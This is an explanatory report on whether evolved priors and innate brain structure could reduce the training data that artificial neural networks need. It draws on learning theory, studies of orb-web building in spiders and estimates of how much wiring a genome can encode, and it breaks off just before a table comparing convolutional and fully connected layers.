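# Can evolved priors and innate structure replace large amounts of learning data in artificial agents?

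## What are priors and innate structure, and what gap are they meant to explain?

Artificial neural networks usually need far more data than people or other animals to reach a comparable level of skill. One explanation is that natural selection has shaped animal brains over hundreds of millions of years, so an animal begins life with wiring and tendencies that reduce how much it must learn from experience. If this is right, engineers might be able to build comparable structure into artificial systems and train them on much less data. How much less depends on what such structure does for a learner and how large the data gap between networks and animals is.

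### Networks, weights and priors

An artificial neural network is a program made of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the first affects the second. The weights hold what the network has learned. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) notes that a network of N units needs about N² weights if every unit connects to every other, so a thousand units need about a million.

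Training sets the network's weights. The network produces an output from each input, and a formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the correct one. An algorithm, usually a form of gradient descent, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats over many examples. A language model trains mostly by predicting the next token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word on average. Developers begin with pretraining, a long phase of training on broad data, and then teach the model particular tasks.

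Before training starts, the network has an architecture, which fixes what units it has and which of them can connect. It also has initial weights, the starting strengths of those connections, which engineers usually draw at random. Together these give the network a prior, which is in effect the set of assumptions it starts with before it sees any data. The prior makes some things easier to learn from the data than others.

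Even random initial weights carry a prior. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) showed this with networks that had to learn a rule assigning a 0 or a 1 to each of 128 possible inputs. The networks were trained on 64 inputs and tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 rules fit the training data perfectly, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance on the test inputs. The networks did much better when the true rule was simple, because random weights produce simple rules far more often than picking rules at random does. Drawing the initial weights from a wider range, without changing the architecture, weakened this bias towards simplicity and significantly increased errors on simple rules.

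In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) describe experiments by the psychologist John Garcia on how rats learn to avoid poisoned bait. A rat that feels sick after eating an unfamiliar food will often avoid that food afterwards. If an electric shock follows the meal instead, the rat does not learn to avoid the food, even after repeated trials. It also does not learn to connect a sound with nausea. The rat in effect assumes that food can cause sickness but is unlikely to cause shocks.

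The rats seem to have an evolved prior, meaning one that natural selection has built in through the genome. Innate structure is the physical counterpart of such a prior and consists of the wiring, reflexes, drives and learning rules that develop without relevant experience. Zador describes evolution and learning as two nested searches. In the outer loop, selection acts on genomes over many generations. In the inner loop, lifetime learning changes each individual's brain through its own experience. An artificial network that starts from random weights has to do the work of both loops in a single training run, so Zador thinks it is a mistake to equate such training with an animal's learning.

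### The size of the gap

Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), AI podcaster Dwarkesh Patel roughly compares how much data people and language models learn from. He assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. At 15 waking hours a day, that is just under 200 million words over 18 years, and Patel estimates the total by adulthood at about 200 million tokens. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

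Dividing ten trillion tokens by 200 million gives a 50,000-fold gap, and a hundred trillion gives a 500,000-fold gap. Patel's figure of "close to a million fold" would take 200 trillion tokens, which is within his range, but the low end of that range gives a gap twenty times smaller.

Other counts of human exposure change the result only moderately. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses an estimate from earlier work of about 100 million words by age 13, with a range of 50 to 200 million. At its conversion rate of 1.3 tokens per word, that range is 65 to 260 million tokens. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives a higher figure of about 350 million words by college age, which at the same conversion rate makes the gap a factor of roughly 22,000 to 220,000. For early childhood alone, *Baby Scale* (2026) compares 10 to 100 million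 words with one to ten trillion for modern models. The gap in words is therefore a factor of somewhere between ten thousand and a million, and a narrower estimate requires choosing a model and an age.

People encounter language alongside sights, sounds and other people, while a text model receives only text. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* warns that comparing the two kinds of "token" may mislead. Patel estimates that counting all the senses would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, reducing the gap to a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. He doubts that the extra input explains much, since blind and deaf people miss a large part of it but have the same general intelligence as everyone else.

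Dividing one total by another is also problematic because sample efficiency compares learners at the same level of skill, and part of a frontier model's data went towards covering more languages and subjects than any person does. Grammar allows a closer comparison. BLiMP, a widely used test, presents pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar and checks whether a model gives the correct sentence the higher probability; guessing scores about 0.5. In *Reading Without a Reader*, a small model with 160 million weights scored 0.744 after training on about 300 billion tokens, and a model with 410 million weights scored 0.805. Those tokens contained some 2,300 times as many words as a 13-year-old has encountered.

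Models trained on about as much text as a child hears still learn a good deal of grammar. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) compares published results and finds that much of the learning happens within the first 10 million words. Going from 10 to 100 million words helps less than one might expect, and on some constructions not at all. Even so, models trained on 100 million words or fewer do not consistently reach human level on any of the syntactic benchmarks it covers. People therefore still do better on grammar with the same amount of data, but these results do not show a million-fold advantage.

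Physical skills show a similar pattern. Patel notes that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience, Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times more data for their self-driving systems.

### How a prior saves data

In simple cases one can calculate what a prior is worth. Suppose a learner has to pick the right rule from a finite set of candidates, or hypotheses. Write |H| for the number of hypotheses, ε for the error rate the learner may end up with, and δ for the acceptable chance of ending up with something worse. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that the following number of examples, m, is enough:

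m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The proof starts with a bad rule, meaning one that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases. Such a rule has a chance below 1 − ε of giving the right answer on a random example, so its chance of getting m independent examples right is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no larger than e^(−εm). With |H| rules in the set, the chance that at least one bad rule gets all m examples right is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

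If ε and δ are both 0.05, the learner will, with 95 per cent confidence, be right at least 95 per cent of the time. About 13,900 examples are enough for 2^1000 candidate rules, which is the number that a thousand yes-or-no questions can tell apart. If a prior has already cut the candidates to 2^20 (about a million), about 340 examples are enough.

| Rules still possible | Yes-or-no questions left open | Examples that suffice |
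|---|---|---|
| 2^1000 | 1,000 | about 13,900 |
| 2^500 | 500 | about 7,000 |
| 2^100 | 100 | about 1,450 |
| 2^20 | 20 | about 340 |

Each question that the prior settles saves about 14 examples. Because this saving is constant, a prior that rules out all but a tiny fraction of the candidates may still save only half the data, as the step from 2^1000 to 2^500 shows. To save nearly all of it, the prior has to settle nearly all of the questions. The bound gives only a sufficient number of examples, and it assumes that they are independent and come from one unchanging source, so it explains how priors save data but cannot be used to measure how much any real brain has saved.

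All of this holds only if the prior allows the true rule. If the prior excludes it, the learner is left with an error that more data will not remove. Mingard and colleagues tested the effect by barring their learners from using any rule above a chosen level of complexity. When the limit was below the complexity of the true rule, the learners typically could not even fit the training examples. Errors on unseen inputs were lowest when the limit was just high enough to allow the true rule. As the limit rose further, the errors of a learner choosing at random increased steadily, while those of networks already strongly biased towards simplicity hardly changed.

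A prior can also favour some answers without excluding the rest, and Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that this is usually the better design. His example of a strict prior is the convolutional network, which is common in image recognition. It is a fully connected network with many connections removed and others forced to share the same weight, so that it handles a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the picture. Zador cites the same architecture as the kind of constraint one would expect evolution to produce in an animal. According to Wilson, however, networks that are only biased towards such symmetries often do as well as networks with the symmetry built in, and do significantly better when the data follow the symmetry only roughly or not at all.

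The bound that Wilson uses replaces ln|H| with ln(1/P(h)), where P(h) is the prior weight of rule h. It needs more data because it does not require any rule to be perfect. A rule with a prior weight of 2^−20 needs about 3,400 examples to bring its true error within 0.05 of its training error, compared with 340 in the stricter setting. A rule with a far smaller weight needs even more examples, but the learner can still reach it with enough data.

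No learner can avoid having a prior. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a version of the no-free-lunch theorem. For any learning algorithm that sees fewer examples than half the number of possible inputs, there is a task that another learner could perform perfectly but on which this algorithm has at least a one-in-seven chance of being wrong in an eighth of cases or more. Researchers can still dispute where a learner's prior comes from, how much it contains and how well it fits the tasks the learner will face.

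### A head start and faster learning

"Needing less data" can mean two things, which discussions of evolution often conflate. A learner may begin with some of the skill already in place, or it may begin with none and gain more from each example. In *Transfer Learning*, a survey of methods for carrying knowledge from one task to another, Torrey and Shavlik (2009) distinguish these on a graph of performance against training, where the first makes the curve start higher and the second makes it climb more steeply. The curve can also level off at a higher point. When the carried-over knowledge makes performance worse, they call it negative transfer.

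Suppose two learners both need to reach a score of 90. One starts at 60 and gains one point an hour, while the other starts at zero and gains three. Both need 30 hours of practice, so they look equally efficient by that measure. On a second task, where the first learner's inborn skill is useless, the first needs 90 hours and the second still needs 30 if its speed carries over.

The height at which the curve starts is innate performance, meaning how well an animal or network does a task before any training on it. Rats, for example, avoid the smell of fox urine without having to learn to. Their readiness to link food with sickness instead speeds up learning, because it lets them find out quickly which foods are poisonous, though they don't know this at the start. The prior in the counting example also speeds up learning, since a learner with a million candidate rules may know nothing useful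 at first but still needs only a few hundred examples.

Faster learning need not be inborn. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed vocabulary checklists that parents had filled in for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the evidence a child has gathered about words grows as a power of age. An exponent of 1 would mean that every hour of listening counts equally. The estimated exponents were between 10.6 and 13.3, so a child learns far more from an hour of speech than they did a year or two earlier. Frank also trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard, and found exponents near 1, so their learning did not accelerate.

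Frank suggests that the children accelerate because their memory and processing speed mature in the early years, and because they use the words and grammar they already have to work out new ones. The timetable of maturation could well be innate, but the words and grammar children build on come from lifetime learning. His evidence is a statistical fit to parents' reports, which cannot show how much each source contributes.

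### The claim and the objection

This report examines the claim that evolution has already done much of the learning that artificial networks do from data. Zador argues that animals learn quickly because they are born with highly structured brain connections, and that much of their behaviour needs little learning. A spider, for example, can hunt from birth. The genome is too small to list each connection, so he argues that it holds compact rules for growing them.

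One objection is that evolved priors cannot be the main explanation, because people also learn well in domains too new for evolution to have prepared them, such as programming and driving. Patel adds that an educated adult can learn another programming language without a hundred professors, while AI models, even after pretraining, still need the work of hundreds of human experts for each new skill.

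## How can a spider build a web that it never learnt to build?

Zador's example of a skill present from birth is a spider's hunting. Biologists have better evidence on a related skill, the building of orb webs, the flat, wheel-shaped nets that many spiders use to catch insects. Each thread stays where the spider fastened it, so the finished web records how the spider built it. Researchers can measure the web, cut threads while the spider is building or change the space around it, and infer from the spider's response which rules it follows.

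### The stages and their cues

A spider begins an orb web by laying frame threads around the edge and radii, which run from the frame to the centre like the spokes of a wheel. It adds more radii and builds up the hub, a small mesh of thread in the middle. It then circles outwards from the hub, laying the auxiliary spiral, a temporary scaffold of non-sticky thread. Next it works back from the edge towards the hub, laying the sticky spiral that will hold the prey. *Cues guiding uloborid construction behavior support orb web monophyly* (Eberhard and Barrantes, 2015) reports the same order in all of the more than 100 orb-weaving species that biologists have watched building. Spiders that make other kinds of web use other orders, so the mechanics of construction cannot fully explain this order.

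*Spider webs inspiring soft robotics* (Vollrath and Krink, 2020) describes the two spirals in the web of the garden cross spider, *Araneus diadematus*. The gaps between turns of the auxiliary spiral widen towards the edge, while the turns of the sticky spiral are evenly spaced. The spider cuts away the auxiliary spiral as it replaces it with the sticky one.

Eberhard and Barrantes describe an orb weaver as effectively blind to the lines of its web, which it finds by tapping with its legs. According to Vollrath and Krink, it also senses gravity and the position of each leg, and keeps track of where it is by remembering the path it has just walked.

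The clearest evidence on cues comes from the sticky spiral. At each radius the spider must choose how far from the previous loop to fasten the next one. In 1920 the naturalist R. W. G. Hingston cut out a short piece of the previous loop while a spider was still building. At the radius where the loop was missing, the spider fastened its thread further out, towards the break. On the neighbouring radii, where the loop was intact, the spacing stayed normal. The spider evidently places each loop by feeling for the one before. Later experimenters removed pieces of the auxiliary spiral and found that spiders also use their distance from that scaffold. Eberhard and Barrantes found no sign that thread tension guides the spacing.

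Other cues affect the design of the whole web. In one experiment, Eberhard removed webs after the spiders had laid the non-sticky threads but before they had used any sticky silk. These spiders built larger replacement webs, with more closely spaced loops, than spiders that had lost a complete web. The first group still had their sticky silk, so the supply of silk probably influences the design.

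Eberhard and Barrantes compared the cues that the two main evolutionary lineages of orb weavers use to space the spiral. In the less studied lineage, they observed *Zosis geniculata* at places where a spider had doubled back and left a natural gap in the spiral. When a spider reached such a place from one side, its leg missed the inner loop and the spacing changed, but when it came from the other side, its leg touched the loop and the spacing stayed normal. Spiders in both lineages used the same two reference points, which suggests that they inherit the cue as well as the response to it. Eberhard and Barrantes take the match as support for a single origin of orb webs, which other biologists dispute.

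### Legs as measuring rods

Garden cross spiders can regrow a lost leg, but the new one is much shorter. If a spider measures gaps with its front legs, short legs should disturb the web. Vollrath and Krink compared webs from spiders with normal legs and from spiders whose two front legs on one side had regrown to about half their original length. The spiders with regrown legs built less regular sticky spirals, though their webs still caught prey well. Vollrath and Krink conclude that the spider uses its first pair of legs to measure certain distances, including the gap between sticky loops along a radius. The spider also measures angles with its legs, and measuring them with shorter legs altered the geometry of the web.

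The same researchers built a simulated spider called *Theseus*, which follows explicit rules that each pair a condition with an action. In every cycle, the program checks which conditions hold, moves the spider along the existing threads and then adds or removes a thread. When the researchers gave *Theseus* short front legs on one side, it too built a working web with a less regular spiral. This supports the idea that the legs act as measuring rods, although a simulation can reproduce an animal's errors without sharing its internal workings.

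A regrown leg works within hours of the moult that exposes it, and the spider can build a good web the same day without having practised with a leg of that length. Vollrath and Krink suggest that the sense organs on the new leg, which also have a different shape, adjust the signals so that the brain can run its usual program. They consider this a reasonable assumption but have not tested it directly.

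### Tracking the spider's movements

Andrew Gordus, a biologist at Johns Hopkins University, led a study of how the hackled-orb weaver, *Uloborus diversus*, builds its web (Corver, Wilkerson and colleagues, 2021, *Uloborus diversus web-making*). The researchers filmed six spiders and tracked 26 points on the body, according to ScienceAlert. After labelling the legs and joints by hand in some frames, they trained a neural network to find them in the rest of the video. A second algorithm sorted the movements into types without using labels for the stages of construction. A statistical model then estimated how likely each type of movement was to follow another and used these probabilities to infer which stage the spider was in.

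The spiders used similar sets of movements throughout but combined them differently at each stage. *The orb weaver's step by step guide*, a journal's summary of the study, reports that slow pulls of silk were more common while the spiders laid radii, and sweeps of the legs during the sticky spiral. The spiders paused most often while making the proto-web, a loose tangle of thread that comes before the regular structure and may let them check the site. The model could usually identify the stage from the movements alone, but it could not reliably distinguish the proto-web from the radii. The researchers think the spider moves in much the same way in both stages, and that the structures differ because of where on the web it is.

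Different spiders made largely the same sequences of movements within a stage, even when a spider went through the stages in an unusual order. Gordus told The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2021) that spiders could return to an earlier stage, so he does not regard the transitions as hardwired. The inherited program therefore seems to contain standard routines that the spider can repeat when conditions require it. Six spiders are a small sample, but the uniform order of construction in more than 100 species also supports this conclusion.

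Researchers do not yet know how the spider's nervous system produces these routines. *A three-dimensional immunofluorescence atlas of the brain of the hackled-orb weaver spider* (Artiushin, Corver and Gordus, 2026) maps the brain of *Uloborus diversus* and identifies several structures that together might be the spider's counterpart to the central complex, a region that helps insects to orient themselves and move. The atlas shows anatomy and the location of signalling chemicals, which can guide later experiments, but it does not show what any of these structures does during web-building.

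In a newer study from the laboratory, *Dynamic vibration-driven feedback shapes predator–prey interactions in an orb-weaving spider*, Hung, Corver and Gordus (2026) filmed the vibrations that trapped fruit flies sent through the web. When these weakened, the spider often crouched or shook the web, and the fly's vibrations then became stronger. The spider acts on the web and responds to the resulting vibrations, as it does when it taps for a thread, but this experiment did not examine web-building. The evidence that web-building is inborn is still behavioural, and the neural circuit behind it is not known.

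### Evidence that the skill is unlearned

Orb weavers start building webs as soon as they leave the egg sac, and the behaviour shows little sign of learning, according to *Complex behavioral plasticity is not reduced in spiderlings with miniature brains* (Quesada-Hidalgo, Eberhard and Barrantes, 2021). In some species of the family Uloboridae, the first web has a different design and the ordinary orb appears after a moult, which suggests that the change comes from maturation.

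Quesada-Hidalgo and colleagues wanted to know whether a very small brain limits how flexibly a spider can build. They studied *Leucauge argyra*, whose adult females weigh about 80 milligrams and normally make webs 80 to 100 centimetres across. The spiderlings weighed about 0.1 to 1 milligram, so the smallest were several hundred times lighter than the adults. The spiderlings' webs in the field spanned 6 to 20 centimetres.

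The researchers placed each spiderling in a cylinder with a diameter of 24, 18, 9 or 5 millimetres, assigned at random with respect to the spider's size. They used each spider only once. None completed an orb in the narrowest cylinders, so the analysis covers webs from the other three sizes and from the field. For adults, the researchers used an earlier experiment in which Barrantes and Eberhard confined females in containers 5 to 14 centimetres across.

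To fit a web into such a space, the spiders changed its proportions as well as its size. Both spiderlings and adults laid fewer frame threads, radii and sticky loops, placed the sticky loops closer together, and gave the hub a larger share of the web. The researchers measured how 17 features changed with the web's total area. Only one, the area covered by the sticky spiral, changed at a significantly different rate in spiderlings and adults. Because many of the features depend on one another, the researchers conservatively estimate that the spiders made at least seven independent kinds of adjustment.

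The researchers compared precision by measuring how widely individual webs scattered around the overall trend. A narrow scatter means that spiders respond consistently to a given amount of space.

| Scatter around the trend | Number of features |
|---|---|
| Similar in spiderlings and adults | 10 |
| Narrower in spiderlings | 5 |
| Wider in spiderlings | 2 |

The spiderlings were therefore about as precise as adults, and more precise on some features. They did worse on only two features, the shares of the web taken up by the hub and by the open zone around it.

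The experiment does not completely separate inheritance from experience, because the researchers collected the spiderlings in the field, where many had already built webs and some had moulted several times since leaving the egg sac. They infer that the adjustments are pre-programmed because spiders start building webs early and make similar, smaller adjustments in nature. The comparison does show, more narrowly, that the adults' longer experience brought no general gain in precision.

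Part of the explanation may be that the spiderling already has nearly all its nerve cells. The researchers roughly estimated the number of neurons in a related species, *Leucauge mariana*, by dividing the volume of the brain's outer layer, which contains the cell bodies, by the average volume of a cell body. They got about 123,000 for a spiderling and 137,000 for an adult. The spiderling's brain has only about 4 per cent of the adult's volume, but its neurons are much smaller. The researchers stress that nobody knows how the number of neurons affects flexibility in web-building.

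Spiders also keep to their basic routine in unfamiliar conditions. *Dynamic environments do not appear to constrain spider web building behaviour* reports that spiders building in frames kept in motion by a shaker showed no significant change in how long they took or how far they walked, and that experience had no effect. In *Spiders in space*, spiders in orbit built their first webs within 48 hours of release and followed the usual sequence. They used light to orient their webs in the absence of gravity, as Inside Science notes in *Choreographed Web-Building Routines Showcase Spiders' Architect Tendencies* (2021). Their ancestors had never been weightless, so an inherited routine can work in conditions in which it did not evolve.

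### What experience does change

Spiders do learn some things. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Single-cell transcriptomics reveals the brain evolution of web-building spiders*, cite earlier work in which web-building spiders remembered the type, size and location of a single prey item and changed the properties of their webs according to what they had caught before. An individual can thus adjust an inherited design to the insects around it.

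Body size may affect a spider's memory but not its web-building. Quesada-Hidalgo and colleagues describe an experiment in which experimenters took prey from *Pholcus phalangioides*, a spider that does not build orb webs, and delayed its search for the prey by up to 16 minutes. Small spiderlings apparently forgot the prey sooner, judging by how long they searched. The comparison with web-building involves different species and tasks, but it suggests that a tiny spider can have a complete building routine and still be worse at remembering what happens to it.

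A spider can change its web without learning. Hungry spiders make stickier webs and older spiders make more irregular ones, according to Inside Science. In *Phenotypic plasticity in an extended phenotype*, a cobweb spider altered its web when the supply of prey changed. Hunger or silk reserves could cause such a change without any memory of past catches, so an experimenter has to rule them out before attributing the change to learning.

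Jin and colleagues also found a genetic link between web-building and memory. They looked for genes that natural selection had favoured in the common ancestor of three web-building species. About 42 per cent of these genes were highly active in the brain, and many were especially active in cells resembling those of the mushroom body, a centre for learning and memory in insects. They then reduced the activity of one such gene, called *ben*, in *Hylyphantes graminicola*, which does not build orbs. The treated spiders laid fewer of the sticky-ended threads that slow an insect's escape. They also caught fewer flies, although that test had only five spiders per group. Because *ben* affects communication between nerve cells, reducing its activity could impair many kinds of behaviour. The result suggests that selection may have improved spiders' memory alongside their inherited routines, but it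 does not show that they learn to build.

### Zador's argument from early competence

Zador bases a general argument on animals that can do a great deal soon after birth. He begins with the amount of data needed for supervised learning, which is learning from examples labelled with the right answer. Researchers used more than ten million such examples to train one system to answer questions about pictures. A child asking one question a second, day and night, would need almost four months to collect as many answers, and most of what children see is unlabelled. Many researchers therefore suppose that children rely mainly on unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled experience.

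Zador accepts that evolution may have produced a powerful unsupervised algorithm, but he doubts that it explains everything. Many animals function well after about 12 days of life, or about a day, or less. A colt can walk within hours of birth. In that time, he argues, even the cleverest algorithm might not learn enough from the animal's experience to explain what it can do. Much of the behaviour must therefore come from innate structure.

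The argument is strongest where a skill appears before any relevant experience. A spiderling's first web is such a case, because the animal has made no earlier webs to learn from. Zador also mentions squirrels, which can jump from tree to tree within months of birth, but this example is weaker because those months contain millions of seconds in which to see, move and practise. The argument also applies less directly to people, whom Zador calls an outlier because we spend longer immature and learning than perhaps any other animal. Early competence in spiders and colts shows that evolution can supply skills without lifetime learning, but not how much of an adult human's ability came that way.

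Zador then uses a hypothetical example to explain why natural selection would favour inborn skills. One species has 98 per cent of its mature performance at birth, where performance means how well an individual survives and reproduces. A competing species has 50 per cent and needs a month of learning to catch up. If the two reach the same mature level and are otherwise equal, the first species will outcompete the second because more of its young survive the first month and its generations are shorter.

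Learning is worthwhile when it eventually leads to better performance than inborn behaviour can reach. This is likely when conditions change within a single lifetime. A fruit-eating animal might evolve a tendency to look for trees, but it still has to learn where fruit grows in its own surroundings.

A simple calculation shows how lifespan enters this trade-off. Let an animal that relies on inborn behaviour perform at a constant level *a*. A learner starts at 50, improves steadily for a month and then stays at a higher level *b*. Over a life of *L* months, where *L* is at least one, the totals are:

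Inborn: *aL*

Learner: (50 + *b*)/2 + *b*(*L* − 1)

The learner does better when *L* is greater than (*b* − 50) / (2(*b* − *a*)). If inborn behaviour reaches 98 and learning reaches 100, the learner has to live more than 12.5 months to make up for its poor start. If inborn behaviour reaches only 90, the threshold falls to 2.5 months. This calculation leaves out the risk of dying while still incompetent and the advantage of breeding early, both of which favour inborn skill. The result fits Zador's observation that most behaviour in insects and other short-lived animals is innate.

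This reasoning is about the harm of being incompetent while young, which is a separate problem from needing a lot of data. A developer can train a network for months before anyone depends on it, and performing poorly during training does not destroy it. Artificial systems therefore mostly lack the pressure that made inborn skill worthwhile for spiders, unless their training is expensive or takes place where mistakes cause harm.

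### How far the comparison reaches

Inside Science describes the spider as starting without the final plan in mind, and the experiments on its cues explain how that can work. The position of each thread helps to determine where the spider puts the next one. Biologists call this stigmergy, meaning that the trace left by one action guides the next. The same few rules can produce a different web at every site because the spider takes its measurements from the site and the existing threads.

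*Theseus* shows that such a builder needs to store little. In a second version of the program, Vollrath and Krink encoded the settings of its building rules as simulated genes, which could mutate and recombine. Each virtual spider gained energy from the prey its web caught and spent it on silk and building time. The more successful spiders left more offspring. In one run of 200 generations with many small prey, especially below the hub, the population evolved an asymmetric web suited to where the prey arrived. All the adaptation happened through evolution, the outer loop of a nested search, and no individual had to learn anything during its life.

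The researchers nevertheless gave that outer loop a large head start by deriving the form of the rules from detailed observation of real spiders. The simulated evolution then adjusted those rules. *Theseus* needs no training examples of webs, but biologists had to study a great many webs before anyone could write it. Built-in rules of this kind replace a machine's training data with human research, so they are worthwhile only when people can work out the rules with reasonable effort.

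In terms of the counting example, inheritance has settled almost every question about how to build a web, so the spider's first attempt succeeds. This is high innate performance on one task, which is little evidence of whether the spider learns other tasks quickly. These experiments provide no evidence that an inherited building routine would help it with an unrelated problem.

Inherited behaviour can be precise and flexible, contrary to a common assumption. A spiderling can adjust at least seven aspects of its web's design to fit a tiny cylinder, about as precisely as an adult. But this flexibility depends on information that the spider can collect by touch as it works. A rule for spacing threads works at a new site because the spider can measure the missing distances there. No similar rule lets an animal derive the location of a distant fruit grove or the meaning of an unfamiliar word.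 It has to learn such facts or inherit them individually, and the compactness of the spider's rules is no reason to think that a genome could hold many of them.

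## How much of a brain's wiring can a genome specify?

An animal's genome is a string of DNA base pairs. Each base pair takes one of four forms, so it holds two bits of information, enough to answer two yes-or-no questions. Animals inherit evolution's contribution to their brains mainly through the genome, which for most animals is far too short to list the brain's connections one by one. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck, though biologists recognised it long before he named it.

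### Counting the bits

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and its genome of about 100 million base pairs can hold up to 200 million bits. A table showing which neurons connect to which needs one bit for each of its 302² cells. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) puts the total at about 90,000 bits, or a few times more if the table also records the strength of each connection. The genome could hold the one-bit table about 2,000 times over. Zador adds that worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring, as one would expect if the genome listed every connection, but precise growth rules could produce the same uniformity.

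The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, so it can hold at most 6.2 billion bits. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with at least a thousand synapses (connections to other neurons), or 10^14 in all. Specifying one target among 10^11 neurons takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits. Listing every connection therefore takes about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Shuvaev and colleagues consider only the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and find that the genome's capacity is five to six orders of magnitude too small. De Domenico (2025), in *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems*, calculates the storage needed for the whole brain's wiring in two other ways, both of which need more bits than listing each connection's target.

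| What the genome would have to store | Bits needed | Bits needed ÷ genome's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Worm: yes or no for every pair of neurons | 9 × 10^4 | 0.0005 |
| Human cortex: existing connections only | 10^15 | 160,000 |
| Human brain: existing connections, 37 bits each | 3.7 × 10^15 | 600,000 |
| Human brain: existing connections, in a standard 64-bit code | 1.3 × 10^16 | 2 million |
| Human brain: yes or no for every pair of neurons | 10^22 | 1.6 trillion |

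Even small brains can exceed this limit. A genome the size of ours could hold a complete table of which neurons connect to which for only about 79,000 neurons. *Leucauge* spiderlings, which build precise webs, have roughly 123,000, and their table would take 15 billion bits. A list of only the existing connections could be much shorter, so this does not prove that the spider's genome relies on wiring rules.

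At two bits each, the human genome's 3.1 billion base pairs take up about 0.8 gigabytes. The figure often given, including by Patel in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, is 3 gigabytes, which assumes eight bits per base pair, as in a plain text file. The smaller figure strengthens Patel's argument that the genome is too small to store anything like the weights of a frontier model, which take up terabytes.

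### Why the brain's share is smaller

The figure of 0.8 gigabytes is an upper bound, because the same genome also builds the rest of the body and much of its sequence may do very little. Only 1 to 2 per cent of it codes for proteins, though other stretches matter too, for instance by controlling when genes are active. Less than 15 per cent of the human genome is detectably under selection, according to *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022). At two bits per base pair, 15 per cent would hold about 0.12 gigabytes. These regions probably contain less information than that, since different sequences can often do the same job.

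This is not a firm upper limit either. Hledík and colleagues point out that the remaining regions could together hold considerable information. Many traits depend on many variants, each with an effect too small for biologists to detect selection on it.

Genome size is also a poor guide to brain complexity. Zador notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times larger than ours. Even a genome that large would be about 15,000 times too small to list the connections of a human brain. Zador takes the lungfish as a hint that a small genome may be useful, because it favours general wiring rules over ones that fit past conditions too closely. The lungfish shows that genomes can grow much larger than ours, but ours could have stayed small for reasons unrelated to the brain.

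### How wiring rules escape the limit

A genome can encode rules for making connections instead of listing each one. A simple example is a grid in which each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours. Listing the connections of a billion neurons in such a grid would take about 120 billion bits, but the rule fits in a sentence and works for a grid of any size.

Other rules depend on the type of cell. Growing nerve fibres find their destinations using marker molecules on the surfaces of neurons. The genome then needs to specify only which types connect, and how readily. With 100 types, that takes a table of 10,000 probabilities, however many neurons there are. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) proposes compressing such a table by deriving it from interactions among a few genes. With ten genes, three small tables (100 × 10, 10 × 10 and 10 × 100)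 would replace the large one, leaving 2,100 numbers.

Development can also repeat a module. Many brain regions consist of similar columns of cells, and neuroscientists have long speculated that the whole cortex is made of copies of one basic circuit. Some structure may form without a plan. In models of the visual cortex, simple rules for how connections change with use can produce groups of neurons that respond to edges at the same angle.

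Rules like these leave many details open. De Domenico stresses that development is noisy and affected by the environment, so the same genome does not produce exactly the same wiring twice. An inborn skill therefore has to work despite differences in individual connections. *Decoding Cortical Microcircuits* (2025) works backwards from the finished brain, looking for a compact description of the wiring in a mouse's visual cortex, and cites the genomic bottleneck as a reason to expect that one exists. But experience also shapes a grown animal's wiring, so such a description would not isolate what the mouse inherited.

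Shuvaev and colleagues point out that repeated modules cannot directly encode specialised knowledge, such as how to build a web or that the smell of a fox means danger. Yet spiders and other animals inherit such knowledge. Closely related species of deer mice, for example, dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. Zador reports that young raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. The genome must therefore contain some quite specific instructions as well as general rules.

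Some of these may require little genetic information. If the cells that detect fox odour already carry a distinctive marker, one more rule could connect them to fear circuits. Unrelated facts, such as the locations of fruit groves, can't be encoded so compactly.

### Does a small genome mean a small prior?

Patel infers from the size of the genome that evolution cannot have supplied the equivalent of pretrained weights. The argument is sound for an arbitrary set of weights. Genomes of 6.2 billion bits can specify at most 2^(6.2 billion) different starting networks, but a human brain has at least 2^(10^15) possible wirings, so almost none of them can be specified by a genome of that size.

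Evolution only has to produce a wiring that works, not every possible wiring, and some networks that work well have short descriptions. Shuvaev and colleagues, and more recently *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), found such artificial networks by generating the weights from a much smaller code. Zador's extreme example of a short description is an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. The instruction specifies a very large set of weights, but finding them still requires a search, which a brain that inherited the instruction would have to carry out during its own lifetime.

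A short rule can also save a great deal of data without supplying any weights. Take a network layer that turns an image of 28 × 28 pixels into a map of the same size. If every pixel connects to every point on the map, the layer has 784², or 614,656, weights. A convolutional layer instead applies one small filter, say of 3 × 3 pixels, at every position, so it has only nine weights to learn. Suppose each weight can take 256 values, which is eight bits. The bound from the counting example, with ε and δ both at 0.05, then gives these figures:

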